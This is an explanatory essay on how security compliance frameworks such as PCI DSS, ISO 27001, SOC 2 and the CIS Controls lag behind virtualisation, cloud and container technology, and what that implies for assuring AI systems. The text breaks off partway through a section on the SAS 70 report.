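# How compliance frameworks lag new technology, and what that implies for AI assurance

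## How control catalogues and audits work

Companies that store data or run software for others usually have to show that they do it securely. Their customers rarely inspect the systems themselves, relying instead on an outside assessor who compares what the company does with a published list of safeguards and reports the result in writing. Each safeguard is called a control; a typical one is reviewing every quarter who has access to which systems. The list is called a control catalogue, whether it holds detailed controls or only general criteria. A compliance framework is a catalogue together with the rules for assessing organisations against it. Four of the best known are PCI DSS, which covers payment cards; the international standard ISO 27001; SOC 2, from the American accountancy profession; and the CIS Controls.

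### From scope to certificate

An assessment begins with scope, meaning the systems, sites and activities that the audit covers. Where the organisation draws this line matters because the assessor does not report on anything outside it. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, requires a merchant to include every system that stores, processes or transmits card data, and any other that could affect the security of that data. If the merchant's network is "flat", with no internal barriers, the whole network is in scope. A merchant can save work by separating its card systems from the rest of the network, which the Council recommends but does not require. A system is out of scope only if an attacker who had taken it over still could not affect the card data, and the assessor must verify the separation.

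The next step is to decide which controls apply, and the frameworks do this very differently. PCI DSS has a fixed list of requirements, and a business can leave out only those that don't apply to it. For example, a shop that stores no card numbers can ignore the rules on storing them. An organisation seeking ISO 27001 certification chooses controls based on its own risk assessment. For SOC 2, the organisation writes its own controls, and the auditor judges whether they meet a set of general criteria.

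The assessor then collects evidence from staff interviews, documents, system settings and records of completed work. Where there are too many accounts or servers to check one by one, the assessor may check a sample, following the Council's detailed rules. The assessor chooses the sample without influence from the organisation. It must include every variant in use, such as each version of an operating system, and must be larger if the organisation has no standard process for the task. It must also change from one assessment to the next, because faults outside a fixed sample could go unnoticed for years. Sampling does not allow the assessor to skip requirements, or the organisation to apply a requirement to only a sample of its systems.

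When the evidence falls short of the control, the assessor records a finding, which ISO auditors call a nonconformity and accountants call an exception. A finding does not necessarily cause the assessment to fail. At the end, the assessor issues a certificate or a report, which is often all a customer sees of the assessment.

### Four frameworks

*PCI DSS Requirements With v4.0.1 Updates For 2024*, by the security firm Cyphere, lists Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB as founders of the Council that writes PCI DSS, and notes that compliance is not a legal requirement. Instead, payment brands and acquirers, the banks that handle card payments for merchants, decide who must comply and who must prove it. Larger businesses generally hire a Qualified Security Assessor, who writes a Report on Compliance, while smaller ones may be allowed to fill in a questionnaire themselves.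 Either way, the business also produces a summary called an Attestation of Compliance, which involves no accountant despite its name. Businesses normally repeat the process every year. According to Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security*, version 4.0.1, published in June 2024, was still current in mid-2026, when the Council invited comments on it.

ISO 27001, published by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, is a management system standard, which means it covers how an organisation manages risks to information rather than how a product performs. Organisations adopt it by choice, often because customers ask. Under the 2022 edition, ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), an organisation must meet all of clauses 4 to 10, which cover areas such as leadership,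 risk assessment and internal audit. Annex A lists possible controls, 93 of them by the count in the Cloud Security Alliance's *How to Prepare for ISO/IEC 27001:2022* (2023), and an organisation may leave out any of these if it gives a reason.

The organisation uses a Statement of Applicability to list the controls it considers necessary, explain why it needs them, record whether it has put them in place, and justify excluding any Annex A controls. The Australian government department DEWR says the Statement is meant to show that the organisation has considered a comprehensive set of candidate controls. *Statement of Applicability ISO 27001:2022* (2023), from the Dutch software company Visma Verzuim, is a public example. It is fifteen pages long, with columns for whether each control applies, the justification and the status. Its scope covers customer information across the development, hosting,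 sales and support of the company's online software, as well as the company's own corporate information. A customer who has only a certificate would have to ask for the Statement to learn which controls the certification covers.

A certification body, vetted by an accreditation body, issues the certificate, which lasts three years. Auditors return each year in between for a shorter surveillance audit, and a full recertification audit starts the next cycle. When ISO publishes a new edition, certificates against the old one stay valid for a transition period. The transition to the 2022 edition lasted 36 months and ended on 31 October 2025, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*.

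The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants writes the criteria behind SOC 2, which cover security and, if the organisation wishes, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* (Pierce, 2026) describes the SOC 2 report as the one that buyers ask most online software companies and data centres for during a sale. Buyers ask for it because, according to KPMG's *SOC 2*, managers who hand a task to a supplier remain accountable for it to their own boards and regulators. Only an independent accounting firm can issue the report. According to the Journal of Accountancy, it contains management's description of the system, management's assertion about the controls, and the accountant's opinion. The profession calls that signed opinion an attestation.

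SOC 2 reports come in two types. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges only whether the controls were suitably designed on a given day. For example, METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) covers the controls of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for catastrophic risks, as of 1 August 2025. The auditor signed it in December. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period. That period can be a year, as in the report of Discourse (2026), a maker of forum software, which runs from June 2025 to May 2026, or as short as the three months in 2024 covered by the software company OneMeta's report. Neither type has an expiry date, but buyers usually want a new report each year, with good reason, since Discourse's auditor warns that controls may become inadequate as conditions change.

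The Center for Internet Security, an American nonprofit, writes the CIS Controls. Version 8.1, from 2024, lists 153 safeguards under 18 headings and sorts them into graded groups so that a small firm can begin with the basics. Organisations use the list voluntarily and mostly assess themselves. They end up with their own score or a consultant's report, rather than a certificate like ISO's that expires.

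### One control, followed to the evidence

People who change jobs, leave, or need a system for a single project tend to keep their access after they stop needing it. The standard remedy is to review access rights, but control catalogues differ widely in how specific their requirements are. PCI DSS requirement 7.2.4, which Microsoft reprints in its customer guidance, requires an organisation to review all user accounts, including vendor accounts, at least every six months. The fuller text on myctrl.tools, a reference site for control catalogues, adds that the organisation must deal with any inappropriate access and that management must acknowledge that the remaining access is appropriate.

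ISO 27001 doesn't set an interval for access reviews. Control 5.18 requires an organisation to review access rights in line with its own policy, so a company whose policy calls for a yearly review can pass with one. SOC 2 is looser still, because criterion CC6.2 covers authorising users before they get access and removing access when the authorisation ends, but doesn't mention periodic reviews. METR and Discourse each chose quarterly reviews as their own way to meet the requirements.

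The evidence of compliance is mundane. PCI DSS has a near-identical requirement, A3.4.1, for organisations that must undergo extra checks. Under the testing procedure, which WithPCI reproduces, the assessor interviews the people responsible and examines the supporting documents. These might include a dated list of accounts with somebody's decision beside each.

Discourse's auditor, Schellman, asked for the completed reviews from a sample of four quarters, which covered the whole year under audit, and found that nobody had done one in two of them. Staff had also missed two of the four quarterly reviews of physical access to the data centres. Schellman nonetheless concluded that the controls had operated effectively. It could do so because the opinion is about whether the controls gave reasonable assurance "in all material respects", and other controls under the same criterion had passed. Managers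 had approved the sampled access requests, and no departed employee in the sample still had an active account. Management replied that it had set up automatic alerts to prompt the staff responsible and escalate unfinished reviews before the deadline. The auditor expresses no opinion on that reply. Customers have to judge for themselves how much the lapse should worry them, and they can do so only if they read as far as the test results.

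The same record might have produced no finding under PCI DSS. Two reviews a year satisfy a six-month rule if they are no more than six months apart. A late review is not automatically a failure under PCI DSS if the organisation has a documented process for catching missed tasks and followed it.

### Requirements, guidance and new technology

Much of what standards bodies publish about a new technology does not bind anyone. A binding requirement is text that an organisation must meet, or justify excluding, to pass an assessment. Supplementary guidance is official advice on applying a catalogue to a technology, and it adds no requirements. For example, the PCI Security Standards Council states that its *PCI DSS Cloud Computing Guidelines* (2013) do "not supersede, replace or extend PCI DSS requirements". The Council now offers more than 60 guidance documents. An assessor may find them useful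 for interpreting a requirement, but has no grounds to fail a merchant merely for ignoring the guidance.

A requirement can also be published before it becomes binding. The copy of PCI DSS requirement 7.2.4 on myctrl.tools includes a note that makes the rule best practice until 31 March 2025 and binding after that. The rule dates from version 4.0, published in March 2022, because version 4.0.1 added and deleted no requirements, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Just Published PCI DSS v4.0.1*. So three years passed between the rule's publication and the day an assessor could fail someone for breaking it. Anyone measuring how slow a catalogue was has to specify which of the two dates they mean.

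Several technologies have spread since the first of these catalogues appeared. The Council's 2013 guidelines define cloud computing as on-demand network access to a shared pool of computing resources, which a customer can quickly take up and give back. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a complete computer, with its own operating system, and one physical machine can host many. A container is a package that holds an application and the files it needs, and it shares its host's operating system with other containers. A large language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it can therefore answer questions or write code. An AI agent is a system, today usually built around such a model, that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a company's databases.

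A technology-neutral control, such as ISO's control on access rights, applies to different technologies without naming any. A technology-specific control names the technology it covers, as ISO's control 5.23 does with cloud services. PCI DSS combines the two approaches by applying its requirements to "system components" and then listing examples, including virtual machines, containers and the tools that manage containers.

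Technology-neutral wording goes out of date slowly, but it leaves interpretation to the auditor. For example, an AI agent might log in to a company's systems under its own account. PCI DSS Requirement 7.2.4 covers user accounts, while separate requirements cover application and system accounts. An assessor would have to decide which kind of account the agent has before checking anything, and two competent assessors could well decide differently.

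### Auditing an organisation and testing a product

All four frameworks are used to assess organisations. The PCI Security Standards Council also has separate software standards, under which assessors evaluate payment software itself and the Council lists what passes. Buying listed software does not by itself make a merchant compliant, because the merchant's own assessor should still verify that the software is properly configured. If someone has customised the software, the assessor must examine it more closely, since it may no longer match the version that passed.

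For METR's report, the auditor examined things such as who can log in to METR's evaluation platform and how staff approve changes to it. The audit did not cover whether METR measures AI models accurately, or the Amazon hosting services that the platform runs on. A certificate under ISO 42001, the standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, is not a test of a model either.

AI assurance includes both kinds of exercise. It is evidence, gathered or checked by someone other than the developer, that an AI system or its maker meets stated expectations. Standards bodies now offer control catalogues as one source of this evidence. Similar catalogues covered cloud computing, mobile devices and containers only after a lag, measured here from a technology's arrival to a stated milestone in the catalogue. The question is whether the AI catalogues are repeating that pattern, and what an audit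 or certificate can show about an AI system in the meantime.

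## PCI DSS: guidance first, requirements later

When a technology spreads through the payment business, the PCI Security Standards Council usually publishes advice on it, called an information supplement, and may add parts of it to PCI DSS years later. Weisz and Bartels, a Council manager and an assessor, describe the process in their presentation *Guidance for Containers and Container Orchestration Tools*. People in the industry propose topics, and a vote decides which go ahead. A special interest group of volunteers from companies that know the subject then writes the text over several rounds, and the payment brands review it and give final approval. For the 2023 group, the Council set aside September 2022 to February 2023 just for choosing the topic and getting started.

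When the PCI Security Standards Council (2011) published its virtualisation supplement, it said it had created the groups to clarify parts of the standard that people found difficult or open to interpretation. More than 30 organisations worked on the supplement under a chair from Citrix, which sells virtualisation software. Members included Bank of America, the retailer LL Bean, several assessor firms and VMware, which also sells virtualisation software. Sellers tend to know a technology best, but they also gain when assessors accept it, so it matters that the brands make the final decision.

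A supplement is only guidance, even with the brands' approval. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Guidance for Containers and Container Orchestration Tools* (2022) carries the usual disclaimer that it "does not add, extend, replace, or supersede requirements" in any of the Council's standards. Assessors therefore have to judge even unfamiliar systems against PCI DSS itself, which can be awkward. For example, version 2.0 of the standard, the Council's *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Data Security Standard* (2010), required merchants to configure their systems in line with industry-accepted hardening standards, which are published lists of secure settings. Eight months later, the Council's *PCI DSS Virtualization Guidelines* (2011) warned that some virtual technologies might have no such standard.

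### From version 2.0 to version 4.0

Virtualisation is an exception to the usual order, because the binding text covered it before the supplement came out. Version 2.0, published in October 2010, listed virtual machines and hypervisors, the software that runs them, among the components in scope. The supplement followed in June 2011.

For cloud computing, the guidance came first. The 2011 guidelines gave it a few pages, and in February 2013 the Council published a whole supplement on it. The April 2018 revision, the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Cloud Computing Guidelines* (2018), added containers as a topic, with about two pages in an appendix. PCI DSS itself did not list cloud components as examples of what is in scope until version 4.0, in March 2022. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Summary of Changes from PCI DSS Version 3.2.1 to 4.0* (2022) classifies that addition as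 a clarification, not a new obligation. This is consistent with the Council's 2013 guidelines, under which PCI DSS already applied to any cloud environment that held card data.

Other parts of version 4.0 did add obligations. Companies that host many customers on shared systems must separate their own environment from their customers' environments, use penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) to confirm that the barriers between customers work, and support customers who need such tests of their own. In 2011, the Council had advised buyers of hosted virtual services to check that the host isolates each customer. Version 2.0 already had a general rule that hosts protect each customer's environment, so version 4.0 mainly made the duty more specific and added a test.

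Advice also came before a rule on telling customers who is responsible for what. In 2011 the Council advised cloud providers to tell customers which requirements they covered. Version 4.0 requires service providers to support customers who ask for that information. The Council's summary gives no origin for either rule, so the resemblance to the earlier advice suggests, but doesn't prove, that the supplements led to the requirements.

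Most of the new rules, including the one on access reviews, did not bind anyone until 31 March 2025. According to an interview in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Now is the Time for Organizations to Adopt the Future-Dated Requirements*, 51 of the 64 new requirements were deferred. These included the rules on separating and testing customers' environments, but the duty to supply information applied from an organisation's first assessment under version 4.0. Slides by Sutcliffe (2023), the Council's head of standards, in *PCI DSS v4.0 Part 3* show that the Council planned to retire the previous version, 3.2.1, a year before the deferred rules took effect, and that it ruled out changing the dates.

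In the same interview, Michael Aminzade of the assessor firm VikingCloud called version 4.0 the first major update in over a decade, but the PCI Security Standards Council's *Summary of Changes Highlights* had announced a three-year cycle for revising the standard, starting with version 2.0.

*New Information Supplement* (Malone, 2022) announced the release of the container supplement on 9 September 2022, six months after version 4.0 came out. Version 4.0.1 added no requirements in 2024, so the supplement's detailed recommendations are still not mandatory.

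The Council handled employees' laptops and phones by widening an existing rule. In 2010, requirement 1.4 called for personal firewall software on mobile or employee-owned computers that connect directly to the internet, such as laptops. The current rule, requirement 1.5.1, covers any computing device that connects both to the card systems and to an untrusted network. The organisation defines the settings, but the security controls must be running, and users must not be able to change them without management's permission. The notes beside the rule mention smartphones and tablets, which the new wording suits much better than the old requirement for a personal firewall.

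### One primary function per server

A shop's website and its card database need different levels of protection, because anyone can reach the website and almost nobody should be able to reach the database. Version 1.2.1 of PCI DSS, from July 2009, therefore required merchants to implement "only one primary function per server". *PCI Requirement 2.2.1*, from the assessor firm KirkpatrickPrice, explains that if an attacker compromises one function on a machine, the others become vulnerable too.

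The rule is easy to check with two physical servers, but with two virtual machines on one physical server, the answer depends on what "server" means. Qualys, a security company, described the old wording as unclear on this point in *PCI DSS 2.0 Published* (2010). Its director of engineering, Sumedh Thakar, complained in The Register's *E-commerce smackdown as PCI standards revised* (2010) that the standards "were not keeping pace with advances in technology". HyTrust, a vendor that belonged to the special interest group, claimed in eWeek's *PCI Updates Data Security Standard to Clarify Virtualization Rules* that such questions had held up companies' cloud plans. Both Qualys and HyTrust had products to sell to those companies, but the ambiguity was real.

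Version 2.0 added a note that merchants using virtualisation must implement "only one primary function per virtual system component". A website and a database could now share a physical machine, provided each had its own virtual machine. For anyone who had been waiting for this before starting a virtualisation project, "the light is now green", according to SecurityWeek's *PCI DSS v2.0 May Accelerate Adoption of Virtualization*. The note stayed in the standard for more than a decade, and appears unchanged in the copy of version 3.2.1 in Cloudaware's *2.2.1 Implement only one primary function per server*.

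Containers raise the question again, because two containers on one host normally share its operating system. Suppose the shop puts its website in one container and its database in another. Under the 2010 wording, an assessor would pass the shop if they treated each container as a virtual component, but fail it if they treated the host as the server. The Council's 2011 guidelines described partitions that share one operating system, which is essentially how containers work. But their advice on scope has no entry for those partitions, though it has entries for hypervisors, virtual machines and several other components.

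Version 4.0 renumbered the rule as 2.2.3 and replaced "server" with "system component". The text, which Cloudaware reproduces in *2.2.3 Primary functions requiring different security levels are managed*, lets merchants keep to one primary function per component, isolate functions that share a component, or secure every function on the component to the level that the most sensitive one needs.

The shop's two containers can therefore pass even if the assessor treats the host as a single component, as long as the isolation is good enough. The requirement doesn't define what counts as good enough. The testing procedure in version 4.0.1 has a separate step for virtualisation but none for containers.

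The Council's 2022 guidance is more helpful. Ordinary containers, such as Docker's, rely on operating system features to keep them apart, which the Council considers "not suitable for higher risk applications". For those it suggests either a sandbox, which adds a protective layer between the container and the host, or a small virtual machine for each container. The second option is close to what version 2.0 allowed in 2010. A company that ignored this advice might still pass if its assessor accepted ordinary container isolation.

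### What the supplements advise

The supplements are often stricter than the standard. In 2011 the Council strongly recommended against putting virtual machines with different security levels on the same physical host, although version 2.0 had just made clear that a merchant could do so. The Council worried that an attacker could break into the less protected machine and use it to reach the other.

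The same concern shaped the advice on scope. If one virtual machine handles card data, its hypervisor and physical host are always in scope, and every other virtual machine on that host generally is too. A merchant can keep some of them out of scope only by isolating them as thoroughly as separate hardware with no connection between them. Network barriers alone aren't enough, because virtual machines can also communicate through shared memory, storage and other resources. The Council thought applying PCI DSS to the whole host would probably be less work than isolating the machines.

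It also identified places where card data could go unnoticed. An unused virtual machine may still contain card numbers, and it misses security updates while switched off. A snapshot, a saved copy of a running machine, can capture unencrypted card numbers that were only briefly in memory.

With cloud computing, merchants and their providers had to divide the security work between them. A merchant that rents basic computing power generally has to secure the operating systems and applications it installs. One that uses finished software over the internet leaves most of this to the provider, but has less control over where its data is stored. In its 2013 guidelines, the Council recommended that the two parties agree who does what for each security requirement, and included a sample table for recording it. An assessment would typically have to cover both the provider's infrastructure and the merchant's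 use of it.

The Council's tone changed over these years. In 2011 it thought some cloud services might be unable to comply, partly because customers could not see the underlying systems or know who else used them. By 2013 it also noted that providers could offer smaller firms better technology and security skills than they had in-house. The 2018 edition encourages customers to compare providers and to confirm that a provider's own assessment covered the services and locations they use.

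The 2022 supplement on containers is more technical. Large organisations run containers with orchestration tools, which start, stop and connect them automatically. Anyone who controls the tool can often control everything it runs. The Council says attackers have got in on several occasions through a tool's control interface left open to the internet. It recommends restricting access to that interface and blocking network traffic between containers unless an application needs it. It also says critical systems should run on dedicated machines within the group that the tool manages, and more sensitive workloads should have a separate group where practical. The Council advises organisations not to use containers if their staff don't understand them.

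Practitioners mostly welcomed the guidance. Dawson (2022), a product manager, wrote in *Breaking down PCI guidance for containers and container orchestration tools*, on the site of the software security company Chainguard, that it was encouraging to have a list companies could act on. The security blogger raesene, writing the day after publication, also liked it, but went through the recommendations and found that Kubernetes, the most common orchestration tool, made several of them hard to follow.

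For example, the Council recommends login credentials that an organisation can revoke, but Kubernetes had no proper way to revoke some of its own credentials. The Council also recommends multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity besides a password, which none of Kubernetes' built-in login methods supported. For Windows containers, it recommends isolation based on Microsoft's Hyper-V, which Kubernetes did not support at the time. These are problems with Kubernetes at least as much as with the guidance, but they suggest why the Council might hesitate to make such recommendations mandatory, since many merchants using the most popular tool on the market would have failed.

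### The customised approach

Version 4.0 introduced another way to deal with technology that the standard's wording doesn't fit. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Highlights* distinguishes a defined approach, following the requirements and tests as written, from a customised approach, which focuses on each requirement's purpose. Organisations using the customised approach design their own control and show that it meets the requirement's stated objective.

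The objective of requirement 2.2.3 is that functions with lower security needs cannot affect the security of functions with higher needs. A merchant that isolates containers in an unusual way could base its case on that objective without having to argue about what counts as a system component.

PCI DSS already allowed compensating controls, but only for organisations that cannot meet a requirement because of a constraint. The customised approach is for those that choose to meet a requirement differently, as the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Compensating Controls vs Customized Approach* explains. The Council expects this approach to work best for organisations with strong risk management.

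The customised approach takes a lot of work. According to WithPCI's *Appendix D Customized Approach*, the organisation must document each customised control, maintain evidence about it, and analyse the risks for each requirement it meets this way. There are no ready-made tests, so the organisation and its assessor have to agree in advance how to check the control. According to a passage of the standard quoted in Ground Labs' *The Customized Approach means you can avoid some controls*, validation takes more documentation and effort than under the defined approach. The option is open to organisations whose assessor writes a full Report on Compliance. In *Preparing for the PCI DSS Customized Approach*, the assessor firm Schellman expected most organisations to keep to the defined approach.

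The customised approach probably reduces the need for new text only a little. It helps when a technology offers a new way to do something PCI DSS already requires. When a technology creates a risk that no requirement addresses, the Council still has to write an objective for it. Even where an objective exists, the assessor needs some basis for deciding whether an unfamiliar control meets it, and supplements can provide that. The Council evidently didn't expect the customised approach to replace new requirements or guidance, since it added 64 requirements in the same version and published the container guidance six months later.

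A less noticeable change in version 4.0 may do more to keep the standard current. The Council replaced "firewalls" and "routers" with "network security controls", and "anti-virus" with "anti-malware", to cover a broader range of technologies. A merchant using a newer kind of product can meet those requirements as written, without having to design and defend its own control.

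## ISO 27001: a standard revised about once a decade

PCI DSS belongs to a single industry, whereas ISO is a federation of national standards bodies that vote on each new standard. ISO has published three editions of ISO 27001, in 2005, 2013 and 2022, and has added controls only by replacing the whole edition.

### Three linked standards

Each control in Annex A of ISO 27001 is a sentence or two long. The wording comes from a companion standard, ISO 27002, which also gives each control's purpose and advice on carrying it out. ISO 27002 uses "should" throughout, while Annex A uses "shall" in the same sentences (ISO, 2022), so only the Annex A wording is binding.

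ISO 27017 adds advice for companies that sell or buy cloud services. It goes through ISO 27002 control by control and, where the cloud makes no difference, refers the reader back to that standard. In the first edition, which ITU's *Cloud computing* reprints, the entry on outsourced development is a single sentence referring back to ISO 27002.

A revision has to start with ISO 27002 because the other two standards build on it. The new ISO 27002 came out in February 2022 and the new ISO 27001 on 25 October that year, but the new ISO 27017 did not come out until the summer of 2026. For more than four years, anyone who used ISO 27017's cloud guidance with the current controls had to translate between two numbering systems.

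ISO first drafted the 2022 changes to Annex A as an amendment. According to *Transition Requirements for ISO/IEC 27001:2022* (2023), from the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), whose members vet certification bodies, ISO's rules allow at most two separate amending documents per standard. ISO had already issued two corrections to the 2013 edition, so it had to publish a new edition. The number of controls fell from 114 to 93, mostly through mergers, and 11 were new.

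### Cloud computing, from silence to control 5.23

No control title mentions the cloud in either *ISO 27001 Domains, Control Objectives, and Controls*, a copy of the 2005 list, or Slater's *ISO 27001:2013 Domains, Control Objectives, and Controls*. The omission is more surprising in the October 2013 list than in the 2005 one, because the PCI Security Standards Council had published a supplement on the cloud eight months earlier.

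Organisations could still treat a cloud provider as a supplier. The 2013 edition required them to control outsourced processes, and the *ISO/IEC 27001 Mapping guide* from BSI, the British standards body, traces that rule to four controls in the 2005 edition. Advice specific to cloud services came with the first edition of ISO 27017, which ISO (2015) dates to December 2015. The International Telecommunication Union, which developed the text jointly with ISO, dates its own version to July of that year.

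The 2022 edition was the first to name the cloud in a control. Control 5.23 requires an organisation to have processes for acquiring, using, managing and leaving cloud services, in line with its own security requirements. The advice in ISO 27002 is much fuller. Suppose a company wants to keep its customers' files with an online storage provider. ISO advises it to define, among other things:

- how it chooses a provider and what it will use the service for
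- which controls the provider manages and which it manages itself
- how it will get assurance that the provider's controls work
- how it will handle security incidents involving the service
- how it will change provider or stop using the service

The contract should cover where the provider may store the files, whether it may subcontract the work, and what help it gives a customer who leaves. ISO also suggests that customers consider asking for notice before the provider moves data to another country. It recognises that many providers won't negotiate their terms. The company should then still review the terms and assess the risks, and its management should formally accept whatever risk remains.

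An auditor could raise a finding against a company with no process for leaving a provider, because the control mentions exit, whereas asking for notice of changes is only advised. *A Guide to the Updated ISO/IEC 27002:2022 Standard, Part 1*, published by ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals, notes that ISO doesn't require written documentation for this control, though ISACA recommends it.

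Certified organisations had until 31 October 2025 to move to the new edition, but anyone seeking a first certificate or a renewal had to use it from 30 April 2024. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the IAF had originally planned for this requirement to start six months earlier. A company that renewed under the old edition in early 2024 therefore did not need an auditor to check control 5.23 until the final deadline, three years after ISO published the control.

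IAF set a minimum of only one extra auditor day for the move, or half a day if the auditor combined it with a renewal. In that time the auditor had to review the updated Statement of Applicability and check that the new or changed controls the client had chosen were in place and effective. IAF did not let auditors rely on documents alone, especially for technical controls.

### How a draft becomes a standard

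ISO's *International harmonized stage codes* describes how a standard is developed. Members of a committee first vote on whether to start the project. Experts then write a working draft, which goes to the committee's national members for comment as a committee draft. The committee may go through several committee drafts before it reaches consensus. National bodies then vote for 12 weeks on a Draft International Standard and for eight weeks on a Final Draft International Standard. Each needs approval from at least 75% of the bodies voting, according to ISO (2025). After publication, ISO reviews the standard periodically and decides whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it.

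The two ballots take 20 weeks. The second edition of ISO 27017 took about four years, so most of that time was spent outside the ballots.

Work on revising ISO/IEC 27017 began in 2022, according to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27017*, a page by the consultancy IsecT. Two ISO committees worked with the International Telecommunication Union and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the groups had to coordinate their schedules. Meanwhile, the 2015 edition came up for review. ISO confirmed it on 27 October 2024, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC 27017:2015* (2015), so it remained the current standard even though its replacement was well advanced.

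The first ballot ran from 3 February to 28 April 2025. ISO released the final draft on 23 March 2026, almost 11 months after that ballot closed. A marked-up copy shows the March date replacing 5 August 2025, which suggests that a version of the final draft existed by the summer of 2025 and that editing took much of the remaining time. The final vote ran from 6 April to 1 June 2026. The International Telecommunication Union's counterpart to the new edition, *Recommendation X.1631* (2025), is dated December 2025, before the final vote began.

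ISO probably published its edition in July 2026. ISO27001security gives August, but ISO (2026) gives July, and the Estonian standards body, EVS, lists the edition as valid from 27 July in *ISO/IEC 27017:2026* (2026).

The new edition has four controls specific to the cloud. The first covers how a provider and its customer share security responsibilities, and the second covers agreements with "cloud service partners", firms that support a provider or a customer. The third covers separating customers on shared virtual systems. The fourth covers detecting and preventing unauthorised use of cloud services, such as an employee opening an account without approval.

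The 2025 draft put these controls in an annex. The final draft puts them directly after the ordinary controls, as 5.38, 5.39, 8.35 and 8.36. The numbering makes them look like a continuation of the 93 controls in ISO 27002, but ISO has not added them to Annex A of ISO 27001, so a certified company doesn't have to explain why it left them out. ISO27001security adds that ISO has no plans for a separate standard for certifying the security of cloud providers.

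The same site criticises the new edition for treating cloud services as a relationship between one provider and one customer, when many suppliers often contribute to a service. This is a little harsh, because the final draft does describe a provider that builds its service on another provider's. But it treats each customer and supplier as a separate pair, which does little to help a customer see the whole supply chain.

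### Mobile devices and containers

ISO dealt with mobile devices much earlier than with the cloud. The 2005 edition, published two years before the first iPhone, already had a control called "Mobile computing and communications". ISO renamed it "Mobile device policy" in the 2013 edition, according to Mindomo's *ISO 27001 Annex A*. In 2022, ISO adopted a broader term that also covers desktop computers.

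| Technology | 2005 edition | 2013 edition | 2022 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | Not named | Not named | 5.23, Information security for use of cloud services |
| Mobile devices | A.11.7.1, Mobile computing and communications | A.6.2.1, Mobile device policy | 8.1, User endpoint devices |
| Containers | Not named | Not named | Not named |

None of the 93 control titles mentions containers. A company that runs containers has to work from general controls, such as those on configuration management, technical vulnerabilities and the segregation of networks. An auditor can use these to ask how the company sets up its containers, keeps them patched and limits the traffic between them. The company has to judge in its risk assessment whether ordinary container isolation is strong enough for a given system.

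The final draft of ISO 27017 does mention containers, in advising cloud providers to set rules on the virtualisation of resources "including servers, containers, and networks", but it doesn't specify what those rules should be. If ISO keeps to its usual pace, its next chance to add containers to Annex A will come in the early 2030s. It may well decide not to, since it has just replaced "mobile device" with a more general term.

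### Risk assessment as an alternative to naming

There is a good argument that the slow revisions matter little, because organisations choose controls to fit their own risks, whether or not Annex A lists them. According to BSI's guide, even the 2005 edition required organisations to review their risk assessments at planned intervals, taking account of changes in technology. A company that moved its customer database to the cloud in 2010 therefore had to consider the new risks, even though no control mentioned the cloud. IAF similarly concluded that the 2022 edition's impact on organisations with a working management system "need not be significant".

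This is convincing for organisations that assess their risks well, but Annex A is there partly to help those that don't. After choosing its controls, an organisation has to compare them with the list in Annex A, which IAF explains is to make sure it has not accidentally left out anything necessary. A company that overlooked the cloud in 2014 would have found controls on suppliers in the list, but nothing to remind it that its online storage provider was a supplier. Since the 2022 edition, the company has had to state whether control 5.23 applies and, if not, why.

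Naming a technology in the standard also changes what auditors must know. A certification body's audit team must collectively know all the controls in ISO 27002 and how organisations implement them. Since 2022, those controls have included one on cloud services. Before then, a team could meet the same requirement without knowing much about the cloud, although a good auditor would have learned about it anyway.

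Customers who see only the certificate can't tell how carefully a company assessed its risks. If the standard has a control for a particular subject, they have some assurance that the company and its auditor at least considered that subject. Control 5.23 lets a company define its own security requirements for the cloud, so any further assurance depends on the company.

### Two sentences on climate change

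ISO itself has argued for naming a specific issue even when a general requirement already covers it. In September 2023, its Technical Management Board approved two additions on climate change to the wording that its management system standards share. The board asked for the amendments to be published "automatically" (ISO, 2024). On 23 February 2024, ISO amended 31 standards, including ISO 27001 and standards for sustainable cocoa and adventure tourism. It published the amendments free of charge.

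The first addition requires an organisation to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue for its management system. The second is a note that customers, regulators and other interested parties can have requirements related to climate change. ISO (2024) acknowledged in a joint statement with IAF that organisations already had to consider every issue that could affect their management systems, but it made the additions so that climate change would not be "overlooked". The same reasoning would have supported naming the cloud in 2013.

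Auditors applied the change immediately. *Inclusion of Climate Change considerations within Management System Standards* (2024), from the British accreditation body UKAS, treats it as a clarification that needs no transition programme or new certificates. UKAS told certification bodies to include the new text in their audits once ISO had published it, and to raise a finding if a client could not show that it had considered climate change. The text went from the board's decision to audits in about five months. Formal adoption in Europe took longer, and the European standards bodies published their version of the ISO 27001 amendment on 11 September 2024, according to Genorma's *EN ISO/IEC 27001:2023/A1:2024* (2024).

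ISO could move this fast because the additions were short and general enough to apply to both cocoa farms and data centres. They only required a company to consider whether climate change was relevant, so nobody had to agree on what it should do about it. ISO could presumably add a sentence about a new technology in the same way, which would prompt companies to consider it and auditors to ask about it. Advice as detailed as that on control 5.23 would still have to go through the committees.

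## SOC 2 and the CIS Controls: general criteria and companion guides

SOC 2 and the CIS Controls can be applied to a new technology without a rewrite, whereas PCI DSS and ISO 27001 have no requirement specific to it until the standards body revises the text. The SOC 2 criteria are so general that a company can bring any technology into its report by writing controls for it. The Center for Internet Security revises its Controls, but between revisions it also publishes separate guides on applying them to particular technologies.

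### SAS 70 as proof of security

SOC 2 replaced the SAS 70 report, which companies had been using for the wrong purpose. When a company pays another firm to run its payroll, that firm's mistakes can end up in the company's accounts, and the company's auditor can't easily check for them. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) adopted the SAS 70 auditing standard in the early 1990s to address this problem. Under it, the payroll firm hired an auditor to examine its controls and write a report that its customers' auditors could rely on. ISACA's *Understanding the New SOC Reports* (2011) explains that the standard covered only controls that affected customers' financial reporting.

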